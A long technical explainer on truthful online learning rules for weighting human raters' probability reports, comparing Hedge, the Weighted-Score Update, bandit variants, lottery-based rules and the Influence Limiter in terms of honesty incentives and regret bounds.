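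Hedge has a similar problem with weight share, but *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) shows that the resulting misreporting is limited. The paper studies forecasters who want to win a contest in which each one's chance of winning equals their final weight share. For any learning rate below 0.25, a forecaster's best report differs from their belief by at most four times the learning rate, whatever the others report. At a rate of 0.05 the limit is 0.2, although the actual shift in the three-rater example is only about 0.004.

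They reason that at a low learning rate, the total weight barely depends on any one report, and a forecaster's own weight is almost linear in their score. They require a bound on how far reports can stray from honest ones, not just on how much a forecaster can gain by straying, because a designer could make the gain tiny by picking the winner mostly at random, and the forecasters' best reports would be just as dishonest as before.

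At very high learning rates, Hedge gives nearly all the weight to whoever has the best record. This can reward misreporting, as Frongillo and colleagues illustrate with one event that has a true probability of 0.5. Alice correctly forecasts 0.5, Bob forecasts 0.9 and Charlie forecasts 0.1. Either Bob or Charlie will have the smallest error, so Alice cannot win, even though she is the best forecaster. By reporting 0 or 1, she raises her chance of winning from zero to one half. This also happens in practice. The winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on the machine-learning site Kaggle admitted to skewing their true predictions.

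Freeman and colleagues show that learning the weights by gradient descent, which may seem more natural to a machine-learning developer, also rewards misreporting, and the incentive can be much stronger. This rule adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the squared error of the combined label. In their example, ten raters have equal shares, nine of them report 0, and the tenth believes 0.6. With a step size of 0.3, the tenth rater's expected share after one round is 0.229 for an honest report and 0.266 for reporting 1. If the signal is 1, the update raises a rater's weight in proportion to the report, so a higher report gains more weight. If the signal is 0, the tenth rater loses little, because their small share contributed little to the error.

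### The Weighted-Score Update

Freeman and colleagues' solution is to update the shares directly and to score each rater against the group. Let $\pi_i$ be rater $i$'s weight share and $\ell_i$ the rater's loss in the round. The *Weighted-Score Update* sets the new share to

$$\pi_i'=\pi_i\left[1-\eta\left(\ell_i-\sum_j\pi_j\ell_j\right)\right]$$

The sum is the average loss of all raters, weighted by their shares. Raters who do better than this average gain share, and raters who do worse lose it. The new shares add up to 1 because the differences from a weighted average cancel when each is multiplied by its weight. The update therefore avoids the division by a total that caused the problem in the three-rater example.

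The proof of truthfulness takes three steps. First, rater $i$'s own loss appears twice in the formula, once directly and once inside the average. Collecting the two terms gives

$$\pi_i'=\pi_i\left[1-\eta(1-\pi_i)\,\ell_i+\eta\sum_{j\neq i}\pi_j\ell_j\right]$$

Second, the last sum contains only other people's losses, which rater $i$'s report cannot change. Third, the rest is a constant minus a positive multiple of $\ell_i$, as long as the rater doesn't already hold the entire share. The rater therefore maximizes the expected new share by minimizing the expected loss, which an honest report does when the loss is proper.

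In the three-rater example, the first rater's honest report of 0.5 leads to a share of 0.3833 if the signal is 1 and 0.3167 if it is 0, so the expected share is 0.3500. Reporting 0.523, which raised the expected share under the squared-error update, now lowers it to 0.34996.

Freeman and colleagues took the idea from *wagering mechanisms*, in which forecasters stake money on their predictions and the pool pays more to those who were more accurate. Here, each rater stakes a fraction $\eta$ of their share each round. Staking all of it would be too harsh. Among 50 raters with equal shares, someone who was completely wrong when everyone else was right would fall from a 2% share to 0.04% in one round and might need many rounds to recover. With $\eta=0.3$, the share falls to 1.4%.

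The update also rewards honest reports from groups that want to maximize their combined share and calculate each member's expected loss from that member's own belief. If a group's total share is $\pi_S$, each member's loss enters the group's next share multiplied by $-\eta\,\pi_i(1-\pi_S)$. This is negative unless the group holds all the weight, so the group gains by lowering each member's expected loss. The update is no better than the squared-error update at stopping two raters from agreeing to report the average of their beliefs, because doing so lowers their combined loss whatever the outcome.

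*Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) explains these results by showing that honest reporting is best whenever a rater's new share decreases linearly with a bounded proper loss. It also shows that the Weighted-Score Update is Hedge with its exponential curve replaced by the tangent line at zero, which is why the two give similar weights at low learning rates. This suggests that rewarding honesty need not reduce accuracy much. When Freeman and colleagues tested the rules on the same forecasts of American football games, the Weighted-Score Update performed almost identically to the ordinary multiplicative rule, though Hedge did better than either.

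### When only one rater reports each round

A system that queries one rater per round, chosen at random in proportion to weight, observes only that rater's loss. The usual correction divides the observed loss by the probability of choosing that rater, which makes the estimate right on average. EXP3, a standard version of Hedge for this situation, uses the enlarged loss in its exponential weight update.

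The division makes the distortion much worse. With $N$ raters at equal weights, each has a $1/N$ chance of selection, so dividing by that chance multiplies the loss by $N$. This has the same effect on the chosen rater's next weight as multiplying the learning rate by $N$. With 20 raters, a nominal rate of 0.05 acts like a rate of 1. A rater who believes 0.8 then does best by reporting 0.90, compared with 0.805 under ordinary Hedge at the same nominal rate.

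Hao and Duan replace the exponential with a straight line here too. If $\theta$ is the probability of selecting the chosen rater and $\ell$ is that rater's loss, the update multiplies a running score by

$$1-\alpha\,\frac{\ell\,(1-\alpha/\theta)}{\theta}$$

The new weight mixes this score with a constant, which keeps every rater's weight above zero. As long as $\alpha$ is smaller than $\theta$, the factor decreases linearly with the loss, so the chosen rater maximizes their expected next weight by reporting honestly.

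Freeman and colleagues adapt the Weighted-Score Update in a similar way for raters who want a larger share, and choose a rater uniformly at random some of the time. Their method needs a small step size to keep the shares between 0 and 1. With 20 raters and uniform choice 10% of the time, the step size can be at most 0.0025. Zimmert and Marinov's update uses the observed loss without dividing it, so it works for any step size below 1. The update is still linear in the loss, so honest reporting still maximizes a rater's expected share in the next round.

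### Four rules and two goals

The best report under each rule can be compared in one case. One rater's belief is 0.6, and two others report 0. All three start with equal weights, the step size or learning rate is 0.3, and the first rater looks only one round ahead.

| Rule | Best report for a large weight | Best report for a large weight share |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 0.8 or higher | 0.5 |
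| Squared-error update (Hao and Duan) | 0.600 | 0.612 |
| Hedge | 0.617 | 0.627 |
| Weighted-Score Update (Freeman and colleagues) | 0.600 | 0.600 |

Under the threshold rule, a rater who wants a larger share of the total weight should report 0.5, which guarantees a weight of 0.5. If the signal is 1, the other two raters have no weight, so this rater gets the entire share. If the signal is 0, the rater still gets 20%. The expected share is 0.68, compared with 0.60 for reporting 0.8.

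In this example, a rater who wants a larger share gains less than 0.0001 by misreporting under either the squared-error update or Hedge, so a developer with a low step size could reasonably use any of the last three rules. However small the gain, the Weighted-Score Update has a practical advantage because raters who want a larger share in the next round can ignore the others' reports. Under the squared-error update or Hedge, a rater must guess those reports to find the best one to give, and Freeman and colleagues consider that extra effort a drawback in itself.

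## What the regret guarantee promises and how long it takes

A truthful update is useful only if it produces good labels. Hao and Duan therefore also prove that the scheme's average loss approaches that of the best single rater. But with five raters, the guarantee takes thousands of rounds to become tight, and a plain average of the same raters can have a lower loss than the best one.

### Regret for squared error

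Suppose each of $T$ rounds has $m$ comparisons. Let $s_{tj}$ be the reference signal for comparison $j$ in round $t$, and let $b_{itj}$ be rater $i$'s belief about it. Regret is then

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\text{label}_{tj}-s_{tj})^2-\min_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(b_{itj}-s_{tj})^2$$

Regret compares labels based on raters' reports with the best rater's beliefs, so it can be high because the weights are wrong or because raters misreported. If everyone reports honestly, only the weights matter, which is why the proof of truthfulness has to come first.

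### The proof in four steps

Let $\ell_i^t$ be rater $i$'s mean squared error in round $t$, and let $\ell_*^t$ be the best rater's. Let $W_t$ be the total weight at the start of the round, and $\bar L_t$ the average of all raters' errors, weighted by their shares of $W_t$. Each of the $N$ raters starts with weight 1, so $W_1=N$. Hao and Duan bound the final total weight from below and from above, then compare the two bounds.

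1. The total weight is at least the best rater's weight, which is a product of factors $1-\alpha\ell_*^t$. For $x$ up to one half, $\ln(1-x)\ge -x-x^2$, so a step size $\alpha$ below one half gives
$$\ln\frac{W_{T+1}}{W_1}\ge-\alpha\sum_t\ell_*^t-\alpha^2T-\ln N$$
2. The total weight falls quickly when raters with large shares are wrong. In each round,
$$\ln\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}\le-\alpha\bar L_t+\frac{\alpha^2}{8}$$
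3. Adding up step 2 over all rounds, combining it with step 1 and dividing by $\alpha$ gives
$$\sum_t\bar L_t-\sum_t\ell_*^t\le\frac{\ln N}{\alpha}+\frac{9\alpha T}{8}$$
4. The squared error of an average is never more than the average of the squared errors. The label's loss is therefore at most $\bar L_t$, and regret obeys the same bound.

The right-hand side in step 3 is smallest when $\alpha=\tfrac23\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$, which gives

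$$R(T)\le3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

Step 2 does not need the extra $\alpha^2/8$, because each round multiplies the total weight by exactly $1-\alpha\bar L_t$, and the logarithm of that factor is at most $-\alpha\bar L_t$. Without the extra term, the best bound is $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$. Freeman and colleagues prove the same bound, $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$ for $K$ raters, for the Weighted-Score Update with a step size of $\sqrt{\ln K/T}$. Their proof is shorter because it follows the best rater's share, which never exceeds 1.

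Step 4 also loosens the bound, because the label's squared error equals $\bar L_t$ minus the weighted variance of the reports. If three raters with equal weights report 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and the signal is 1, their squared errors average 0.357, but the label of 0.5 has a squared error of only 0.25. The more the raters disagree, the more the bound overstates the regret.

### Choosing the step size

Increasing the step size $\alpha$ shrinks the $\ln N/\alpha$ term in step 3, because the system moves weight away from poor raters faster, but it increases the $9\alpha T/8$ term, because the system adjusts the weights too much in response to each round's errors. The recommended step size therefore rises with the number of raters $N$ and falls with the number of rounds $T$.

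Matching the step size to the number of rounds requires the developer to know in advance how long the project will last. Suppose a developer with five raters plans for 2,900 rounds and uses the matching step size of 0.022, but stops after 500. The bound on average regret is then 0.17, compared with 0.12 for a step size chosen for 500 rounds.

Freeman and colleagues describe a standard remedy for when the number of rounds isn't known in advance. The system plans for one round, then two, then four, and so on, choosing a new step size each time. It also resets all the raters' shares to equal at each change, so after round 256, for example, no rater's earlier record counts. This makes the regret bound about 3.4 times as large, raising it to 0.39 per round for five raters and 500 rounds.

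If good raters are available, the standard step size is too small. The $\alpha^2T$ in step 1 allows for a best rater who is completely wrong in every round. If that rater's total loss is $L_*$, then $\alpha^2L_*$ can replace it, and with the tighter version of step 2 the bound becomes $\ln N/\alpha+\alpha L_*$. Suppose the best of five raters has an average squared error of 0.1 over 500 rounds. A step size of 0.18, instead of the standard 0.053, then guarantees an average regret of at most 0.036. To choose this step size, the developer would need a rough idea of the best rater's accuracy beforehand, perhaps from a pilot.

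### How many rounds the guarantee needs

For five raters, Hao and Duan's bound on average regret is about $2.69/\sqrt T$. They give a weekly update as an example of a round.

| Rounds | Step size | Average regret is at most | Time with weekly rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 5 months |
| 116 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 2 years |
| 500 | 0.053 | 0.12 | 10 years |
| 2,900 | 0.022 | 0.05 | 56 years |

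A bound of 0.60 is not useful. A system that ignored its raters and set every label to 0.5 would have a squared error of 0.25 on every comparison, so its average regret could never exceed 0.25. The guarantee doesn't fall below 0.25 until round 116. Hao and Duan's fine-tuning experiment lasted 20 rounds, so the theorem can't explain its results.

Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. Adding raters has a smaller effect, because the number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the number of raters. With 50 raters, reaching a bound of 0.05 takes about 7,000 rounds, 2.4 times as many as with five.

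The bound doesn't depend on the number of comparisons per round. A week counts as one round whether it has 20,000 comparisons or one, because in the worst case a rater makes the same mistake on all of them. In practice, a larger batch gives a more precise measure of each rater's accuracy. A developer who receives reference signals during the week can also update the weights more often. Fifty updates a week for 20 weeks make 1,000 rounds instead of 20, which lowers the bound from 0.60 to 0.085. If the signals arrive only at the end of the week, the developer can't do this, because all of that week's labels must use the old weights.

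These are upper limits, and actual regret may be much lower. They apply to label error and don't directly bound the quality of a language model trained on those labels.

### Newcomers and changing accuracy

A good rater who joins late must catch up with people who already have more weight. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the incumbent's and the newcomer's expected squared errors. Hao and Duan prove that the newcomer's expected weight overtakes the incumbent's within

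$$\frac{\ln(\text{incumbent's weight}/\text{newcomer's weight})}{\alpha\Delta}$$

rounds, rounded up. With five raters and a 500-round plan, a newcomer who starts with a tenth of the incumbent's weight and has an advantage of 0.1 may need about 430 rounds. This is close to the true figure: if the two errors are 0.1 and 0.2, overtaking takes about 427 rounds. Hao and Duan describe the scheme as adapting quickly, but a newcomer who arrives after round 70 would probably not overtake before the project ends. With the larger step size of 0.18, the same newcomer would need about 130 rounds.

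The result assumes that newcomers start with less weight than the incumbent, which the developer has to arrange. Every weight starts at 1 and shrinks. Five raters with an average error of 0.2 would each have a weight of about 0.07 after 250 rounds, so a newcomer who started at 1 would immediately hold 75% of the total. Raters with poor records could then gain influence by opening new accounts. Giving newcomers a lower starting weight removes that incentive but makes good ones wait longer for influence.

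The same calculation applies when an established rater gets worse or another improves. Regret is a poor measure of how well the system handles such changes, because it compares the system's labels with those of a single rater over the whole period. Suppose rater A has an error of 0.1 in the first half and 0.3 in the second, and rater B has the reverse. Each averages 0.2, so a scheme that also averages 0.2 has zero regret, even though switching from A to B halfway would have reduced the average error to 0.1.

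### The best single rater can be a low target

Because the guarantee is measured against the single best rater, weight concentrates on that rater. With five raters, one with an error of 0.1 and four with 0.2, the best rater's share of the weight rises from 20% to 30% after 100 rounds and 79% after 500, using the 500-round step size. This concentration is sensible when one rater knows more than the others combined, but it can waste information when several raters know different things.

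Suppose five raters are each right 70% of the time, make independent errors, and know how accurate they are. Each honestly reports 0.7 or 0.3. A majority vote is right 84% of the time, and several ways of combining the raters also beat any one of them on squared error:

| How the label is made | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| One rater's report | 0.210 |
| Plain average of the five reports | 0.183 |
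| Median of the five reports | 0.155 |
| Share of raters who favor the first answer | 0.132 |
| Adding the raters' log-odds | 0.121 |

A scheme with zero regret would have an error of about 0.21, the worst in the table. Hao and Duan's rule would do better here because equally good raters keep similar weights, so the label stays close to the plain average. But this improvement comes from averaging, and the regret bound doesn't account for it.

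Adding log-odds does best here because the raters' errors are independent. If the raters all make the same mistakes, every method in the table except the last two falls back to 0.21, and those two do worse because they are overconfident.

Freeman and colleagues saw negative regret in a simulation with 50 raters, where every method that averaged reports beat the best individual. They suggest that future work might compare schemes with the best fixed mixture of raters instead, a more demanding target.

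### What "linear regret" means for averages and medians

In their 2024 paper, Hao and Duan prove that plain averaging can have linear regret, meaning regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They prove this only for the worst case described earlier, where one rater is perfect and the others are confidently wrong. A developer who believes the pool fits that case should use weights. Averaging has negative regret for the five independent raters above, so the result is a reason to check the pool before rejecting averaging.

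The median has a similar weakness, because one perfect rater can't move it if most of the others are wrong. But it protects against exaggeration. In the earlier example with beliefs of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, the median is 0.4, and it stays there if the first rater reports 1.0 or the last reports 0. The first rater can move it only by reporting less than 0.4, which lowers the label when that rater wants it higher.

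Hao and Duan's two papers treat the median differently. The 2024 paper assumes that raters want the system to choose their report as the median. If everyone else reports the same number, such as 0.5, a rater who reports anything else has no chance of being chosen, so any shared number is an equilibrium and the rule isn't truthful. The 2026 paper cites the classical result that the median is truthful when people want the outcome to be close to their own view, and proves only that the median's regret can be linear. Its conclusion still lists the median among the untruthful methods, without proving it.

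### When the system sees one rater per round

Querying only one rater per round is cheaper but makes learning slower, because each round reveals only that person's accuracy. The label is also just that person's report, so errors can't cancel out within a round. If raters are honest, the standard method, EXP3, has regret of order $\sqrt{TK\ln K}$, about $\sqrt K$ times the regret with full information.

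Freeman and colleagues' truthful version is called Weighted-Score Update with Uniform Exploration, or WSU-UX. They prove that its regret is at most

$$2(4T)^{2/3}(K\ln K)^{1/3}$$

The exponent of two thirds comes from balancing three sources of regret. Choosing raters uniformly at random a fraction $\gamma$ of the time adds at most $\gamma$ per round. Learning slowly adds $\ln K/\eta$ in total, where $\eta$ is the step size. Dividing each observed loss by the selection probability adds at most $\eta K/\gamma$ per round, because it can make a rarely chosen rater's estimated loss very large. Choosing at random more often reduces this third source but increases the first.

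Freeman and colleagues didn't know whether a better proof could improve the rate. In *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024) constructed sequences of losses on which the regret of WSU-UX grows as $T^{2/3}$, so no better proof can improve the rate. They left open whether a different truthful method could reach $\sqrt T$.

Zimmert and Marinov showed that one can, by making a small change to WSU-UX. If $\theta$ is the probability of choosing the selected rater, they multiply the observed loss by $1-\eta/\theta$ before dividing it by $\theta$. With a step size of 0.01, this reduces the loss by 2% for a rater chosen half the time and by 10% for one chosen a tenth of the time. The adjustment cancels the cost of a best rater who is seldom chosen, and regret falls to order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$. Honest reports still pay because the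 rater's report doesn't affect the multiplier. (Their theorem sets $\gamma=\eta K/2$, but the condition they rely on requires at least $2\eta K$. The larger value gives the same rate.)

The paper also proposes two new methods, LB-Prod and TS-Prod. LB-Prod does not divide by the selection probability, and its regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$. TS-Prod has regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ in the worst case, but only of order $\ln T$ if each rater's losses are random draws from a fixed distribution and one rater is clearly best.

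### A gap in the proof for mixed selection

Hao and Duan's rule for this setting, online mixed selection, uses the same multiplier as Zimmert and Marinov's change to WSU-UX. Hao and Duan claim that their rule's regret is at most $2\sqrt{7NT\ln N}$, but the proof has an error.

Each rater's weight under this rule is $1-\beta$ times the running score, plus the constant $\beta$. Near the end of the proof, the bound contains an extra term, the raters' average loss summed over all rounds, which can grow in proportion to $T$. The proof shrinks this term by replacing the factor $1/N$ in it with $2\beta/N$, on the grounds that $\beta$ is at most one half. But this is valid only if $\beta$ is at least one half, and the recommended $\beta$ approaches zero as $T$ grows.

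Every imperfect rater's score keeps shrinking while the constant $\beta$ stays fixed. Eventually all the weights are close to $\beta$, and the system chooses raters almost uniformly at random.

In a 100,000-round example with the recommended settings, two raters have constant squared errors of 0.2 and 0.3. If we replace the random selections with their averages, the better rater's chance of selection rises from 50% to about 80% near round 26,000, falls to 57% by round 50,000, and ends at 50%. Total regret is about 4,000, twice the claimed maximum of 1,970. In longer runs, average regret per round approaches 0.05, the same as picking a rater by coin toss.

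The problem is hard to see when the best rater is nearly perfect, as in Hao and Duan's simulation, because that rater's score barely falls. WSU-UX avoids the problem by adding its random picks to the raters' shares. Because the shares always sum to 1, the random picks can't outweigh the leading rater.

### What each rate assumes

The proven bounds differ enormously in how long they take to become useful. For five raters:

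| Scheme | Reports seen each round | Bound on regret | Assumption about raters | Rounds until average regret is at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-error update | All | $3\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ | Want a large total weight | 2,900 |
| Weighted-Score Update | All | $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$ | Want a large share next round | 2,600 |
| Hedge, learning rate 0.5 | All | $2\ln K$ | Report honestly | 65 |
| WSU-UX | One | $2(4T)^{2/3}(K\ln K)^{1/3}$ | Want a large share next round | 8.2 million |
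| LB-Prod | One | Order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ | Want a large share next round | About 200,000 |

Hedge's regret bound doesn't grow with the number of rounds. Its proof uses a property of squared error. At learning rates up to one half, $e^{-\eta\times\text{loss}}$ for an averaged label is at least the average of the same quantity over the raters. Multiplying this inequality across rounds limits total regret to $\ln K/\eta$, or 3.2 for five raters and a learning rate of 0.5. The other full-information proofs don't use this property, and they work for a wider range of losses.

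Hedge isn't truthful, so its regret bound applies to raters' reports, not their beliefs. Hao and Duan group it with methods whose average regret doesn't vanish, but they prove only that raters can gain by misreporting to it, and the resulting error is small. At a learning rate of 0.5, a rater who wants a large weight shifts each report by at most about 0.052. If the best rater's beliefs are well calibrated, this adds at most 0.003 to the expected squared error. Over 500 rounds, the bound on expected average regret is then about 0.009, compared with 0.12 for the squared-error update, which is truthful. That update's bound would become the lower of the two only after nearly a million rounds.

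Raters who want a large weight have more reason to exaggerate. In a big crowd where everyone else reports 0, a rater looking one round ahead could gain by shifting a report by about 0.16, which would add about 0.03 to the expected error. A lower learning rate reduces the shift but weakens the regret bound. At a rate of 0.1, these raters add only about 0.0001 to the expected error, and the bound over 500 rounds is 0.032.

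The regret bounds alone are therefore no reason to choose a truthful rule over Hedge. A developer might still prefer a truthful rule because it lets them treat individual reports as honest probabilities, or because it spares raters the work of calculating which report benefits them most. Freeman and colleagues left open whether a truthful rule could match Hedge's $\ln K$ rate on squared error.

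## Raters who plan ahead or want to steer the model

The Weighted-Score Update gives a rater an incentive to report honestly if they want a larger share of the weight next round. But many raters stay for much longer than one round, and some care more about what the model learns than about their weight. Both kinds of rater can have a reason to misreport.

### Why honesty can fail over several rounds

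Freeman and colleagues show that their own update isn't truthful over two rounds. Two raters start with equal shares. The first believes 0.7 in round 1 and 0.6 in round 2, while the second reports 0.4 and then 0. By the first rater's estimate, their squared error in round 2 will be 0.36 lower than the second rater's. If $\pi$ is the first rater's share after round 1 and $\eta$ is the step size, that advantage should raise the share by

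$$\eta\,\pi(1-\pi)\times0.36$$

This gain is largest at $\pi=0.5$, so the rater loses a little whenever round 1 moves the share away from one half. A more cautious first report reduces this loss by making the share vary less. With a step size of 0.3, the best report is 0.698 instead of the honest 0.7, and it raises the expected final share by less than a millionth. (The paper says that a report of 0.699 beats an honest one at step sizes above 0.07, but the correct threshold is about 0.15.) Freeman and colleagues leave open whether the incentive is ever large.

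A larger distortion appears when today's outcome predicts how well the rater will do later. Suppose a rater believes the reference signal will be 1 with probability $q$. For each unit of weight held after this round, the rater expects to accumulate $G_1$ units over the remaining rounds if the signal is 1, and $G_0$ if it is 0. Under Hao and Duan's squared-error update, with a starting weight of 1 and step size $\alpha$, a report of $r$ is worth

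$$q\,G_1\left[1-\alpha(1-r)^2\right]+(1-q)\,G_0\left[1-\alpha r^2\right]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{r}{1-r}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{G_1}{G_0}$$

The rater's best report multiplies the honest odds by $G_1/G_0$. Suppose a driver puts the chance of a jam today at 0.6 and thinks a jam would make the next 20 rounds easier to judge, with an average squared error of 0.05 instead of 0.20. With a step size of 0.1, $G_1/G_0$ is about 1.15 and the best report is 0.63. If the driver cares only about the weight left after those 20 rounds, the best report is 0.67.

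If the rounds are independent, $G_1$ equals $G_0$ and honesty is best again. Frongillo and colleagues derive a formula of the same form for Hedge. It replaces the two futures with how much a slightly better score would raise the final share after each outcome.

### A lottery for every past comparison

In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) study contests in which the best forecaster wins a single prize. They prove that no deterministic rule can make honesty strictly better than every alternative, because there are only finitely many ways to award the prize and infinitely many possible reports. They instead propose holding a lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries.

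Freeman and colleagues adapted this idea to repeated rounds and called the result ELF-X. Each round, the system does the following:

1. For each past comparison, it draws one winner. With $K$ raters, rater $i$ wins with probability $\frac1K(1-\ell_i+\bar\ell)$, where $\ell_i$ is that rater's loss and $\bar\ell$ is the average loss of all the raters.
2. It follows the rater with the most wins, breaking ties at random.
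3. It discards the results and draws every lottery again next round.

If three raters report 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and the signal is 1, their chances of winning that lottery are 0.42, 0.35 and 0.22. A developer who wants an average of the reports can repeat the draws many times and weight each rater's report by the fraction of repetitions in which that rater comes first.

The lotteries remove the curvature that caused the problem in the two-round example. Each lottery has only two outcomes, and winning never leaves the rater worse off than losing. The rater therefore wants the highest possible chance of winning each one, no matter how the system converts wins into influence. That chance falls linearly as the loss rises, so under a proper loss the rater does best by reporting honestly.

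The contest version compares each rater's loss with the average of the others' losses. With two raters who always report 0 or 1, this gives every disputed point to whoever was right, so the system follows the current leader, and its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. ELF-X includes the rater's own loss in the average, which lowers the correct rater's chance of getting a disputed point from 100% to 75%.

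Freeman and colleagues proved that ELF-X is truthful for raters who look ahead, but not that its regret per round shrinks. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, found the first truthful rule with such a guarantee. Their rule, FPL-ELF, hands out penalty points instead of wins:

1. For each past comparison, the system picks one of the $N$ raters at random.
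2. It gives that rater a penalty point with probability $\frac12+\frac14\ell$, where $\ell$ is the rater's loss on that comparison.
3. It adds a tiny random number to each rater's total to break ties, and follows the rater with the lowest total.
4. It draws everything again next round.

Penalties make the leader more stable than wins would. To bound the regret, Komiyama and colleagues analyze a version that keeps its old draws and has the same expected regret as the original. In that version, the leader can lose first place after a new comparison only if the system picks the leader, which happens with probability $1/N$. If the lotteries awarded wins, any other rater could catch up by being picked.

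### What the lotteries cost

FPL-ELF's expected regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{TN}\log T$ when $T$ is at least $N$. If raters were always honest, the best possible rate would be $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. For 100 raters, $\sqrt N$ is 4.7 times $\sqrt{\ln N}$, and FPL-ELF's regret also has the extra factor of $\log T$. The regret is higher because FPL-ELF uses only one rater's loss from each past comparison. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no truthful rule can avoid the $\sqrt N$.

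The difference is large in the earlier example of five raters, one with an average squared error of 0.1 and four with 0.2. After 500 comparisons, the squared-error update gives the best rater 79% of the weight. ELF-X would follow that rater about 49% of the time and FPL-ELF about 29%, compared with 20% for picking at random. Freeman and colleagues found that ELF-X had higher regret than the Weighted-Score Update on football forecasts, especially with many forecasters. They expect the Weighted-Score Update to work better in practice, even with raters who look ahead, because raters in their examples gained so little by lying under that update.

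When the system sees only one rater's report per round, Komiyama and colleagues randomly set aside a fraction $(N/T)^{1/3}$ of the rounds for exploration, where $N$ is the number of raters and $T$ is the number of rounds. With five raters and 5,000 rounds, that is one round in ten on average. In those rounds the system picks a rater uniformly at random, and only those rounds count toward the raters' records. The regret is then of order $T^{2/3}N^{1/3}\log T$. Collecting a second report each round, from a rater chosen at random, restores the $\sqrt{TN}\log T$ rate.

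Both lottery rules are truthful only under *belief independence*. This means that each rater thinks what happens in one round, including the other raters' reports, gives no information about any other round. A rater may still believe that others are more accurate.

Suppose a rival reports 0 today, and you believe their future reports will all be right if this one is right and all wrong if it is wrong. You have a chance of being followed later only if today's signal is 1, so you should report 1 however unlikely you think that signal is. This is the earlier formula with $G_0=0$. Preference data can easily violate the condition, since a rater who misjudges one medical answer may well misjudge the next. Traffic data can too, because a jam at 5:20 makes a jam at 5:40 more likely.

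Frongillo and colleagues instead allow raters to misreport slightly. Under Hedge, a rater's report differs from their belief by at most four times the learning rate, even if the rater cares about any mixture of later rounds. Regret measured against the best rater's beliefs is then at most $2\sqrt{10\,T\ln N}$ for $N$ raters over $T$ rounds. With five raters and 500 rounds, the learning rate that gives this bound is 0.018, so reports stay within about 0.07 of beliefs. With five raters, the bound on average regret takes about 26,000 rounds to fall to 0.05. The bound grows slowly with the number of raters, in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln N}$. The proof requires raters to treat events as independent and not to change their beliefs when they learn what others reported.

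### When weight is only a means

Hao and Duan motivate their work with raters who want influence, but raters in their model maximize the sum of their weights from round 1 to round $T$. A rater's report in round $T$ changes only the weight for round $T+1$, which the sum leaves out, so raters have no reason to be honest or dishonest in the last round.

For raters who really want weight, the developer can fix this by paying a bonus based on the weight after the last round. Komiyama and colleagues include a similar final payoff in their model. A bonus may not be enough for a rater who wants the model to adopt a particular view, because the last round is also a chance to use the weight that rater has built up. If the rater's share is $s$, a lie of size $d$ moves the label by

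$$s\times d$$

In Hao and Duan's experiments, the most accurate rater's share rises above 0.9. With a share of 0.9, a rater who believes 0.2 but reports 1.0 moves the label by 0.72.

Suppose rater A wants the model to favor the first answer in round 3, although A believes it has only a 0.2 chance of being better. Raters B and C always report honestly. A step size of 0.8, much higher than Hao and Duan recommend, makes the weights change visibly in three rounds.

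| Round | A's belief | A's report | B and C each report | Signal | A's weight share | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 33% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 45% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 57% | 0.66 |

If A had reported honestly, the last label would have been 0.20. If A had told the same lie with only a one-third share, the label would have been 0.47, which still favors the second answer. The lie reverses the verdict because A's good record gave A a larger share. A's share would drop to 22% in a fourth round, but there isn't one. A's accumulated weight over the three rounds is 2.98 whether or not A lies in round 3, so Hao and Duan's theorem doesn't apply to this lie.

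Average regret also barely changes when the final label is wrong. In a 500-round project, a completely wrong label in the final round adds at most 0.002 to the average, although that round may shape the model that users receive.

A rater doesn't have to wait for the end. Let $c$ be the value to the rater of moving one label by 1, and let $V$ be the value of all the weight they expect to hold in later rounds. With one comparison per round, a lie of size $d$ gains $c\,s\,d$ and costs about $\alpha V d^2$ on average. The best lie is therefore

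$$d=\frac{c\,s}{2\alpha V}$$

or the largest one possible if that is smaller. Some lie always pays if the rater cares about the label at all, because the gain grows with the size of the lie and the cost with its square. Suppose the rater's share is 0.5, the step size is 0.1 and $c$ is 2% of $V$. The best lie is 0.05. Near the end, when $V$ has fallen to a tenth of its earlier value, it is 0.5.

Large batches reduce the penalty for selective lying. If a round has 20 comparisons and the step size is 0.053, a completely false report on one comparison lowers the rater's weight by at most 0.3%. A rater can answer 19 questions about traffic accurately and use the resulting influence on the one question they care about.

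*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that any method that prevents raters from gaining by lying to steer the model will, in the worst case, produce a model $k$ times worse than the best possible one, where $k$ is the number of raters.

### The Influence Limiter

Another approach is to let raters try to steer the system but limit the damage they can do. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami describe an algorithm they published in 2007 for sites that use people's ratings to suggest films, books or articles. People try to manipulate such sites. On the news site Digg, for example, people could pay to have articles rated highly. An attacker can also open many accounts.

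Their Influence Limiter keeps a credit balance for each rater:

1. Ratings for an item arrive one after another, and the system records how much each one changes the prediction.
2. Once the system learns the target user's own rating, it adds to a rater's balance if the change made the prediction more accurate, and subtracts if it made the prediction less accurate.
3. On the next item, it shrinks the rater's effect so that the worst possible damage is no more than the balance plus a small starting allowance, $c/n$.

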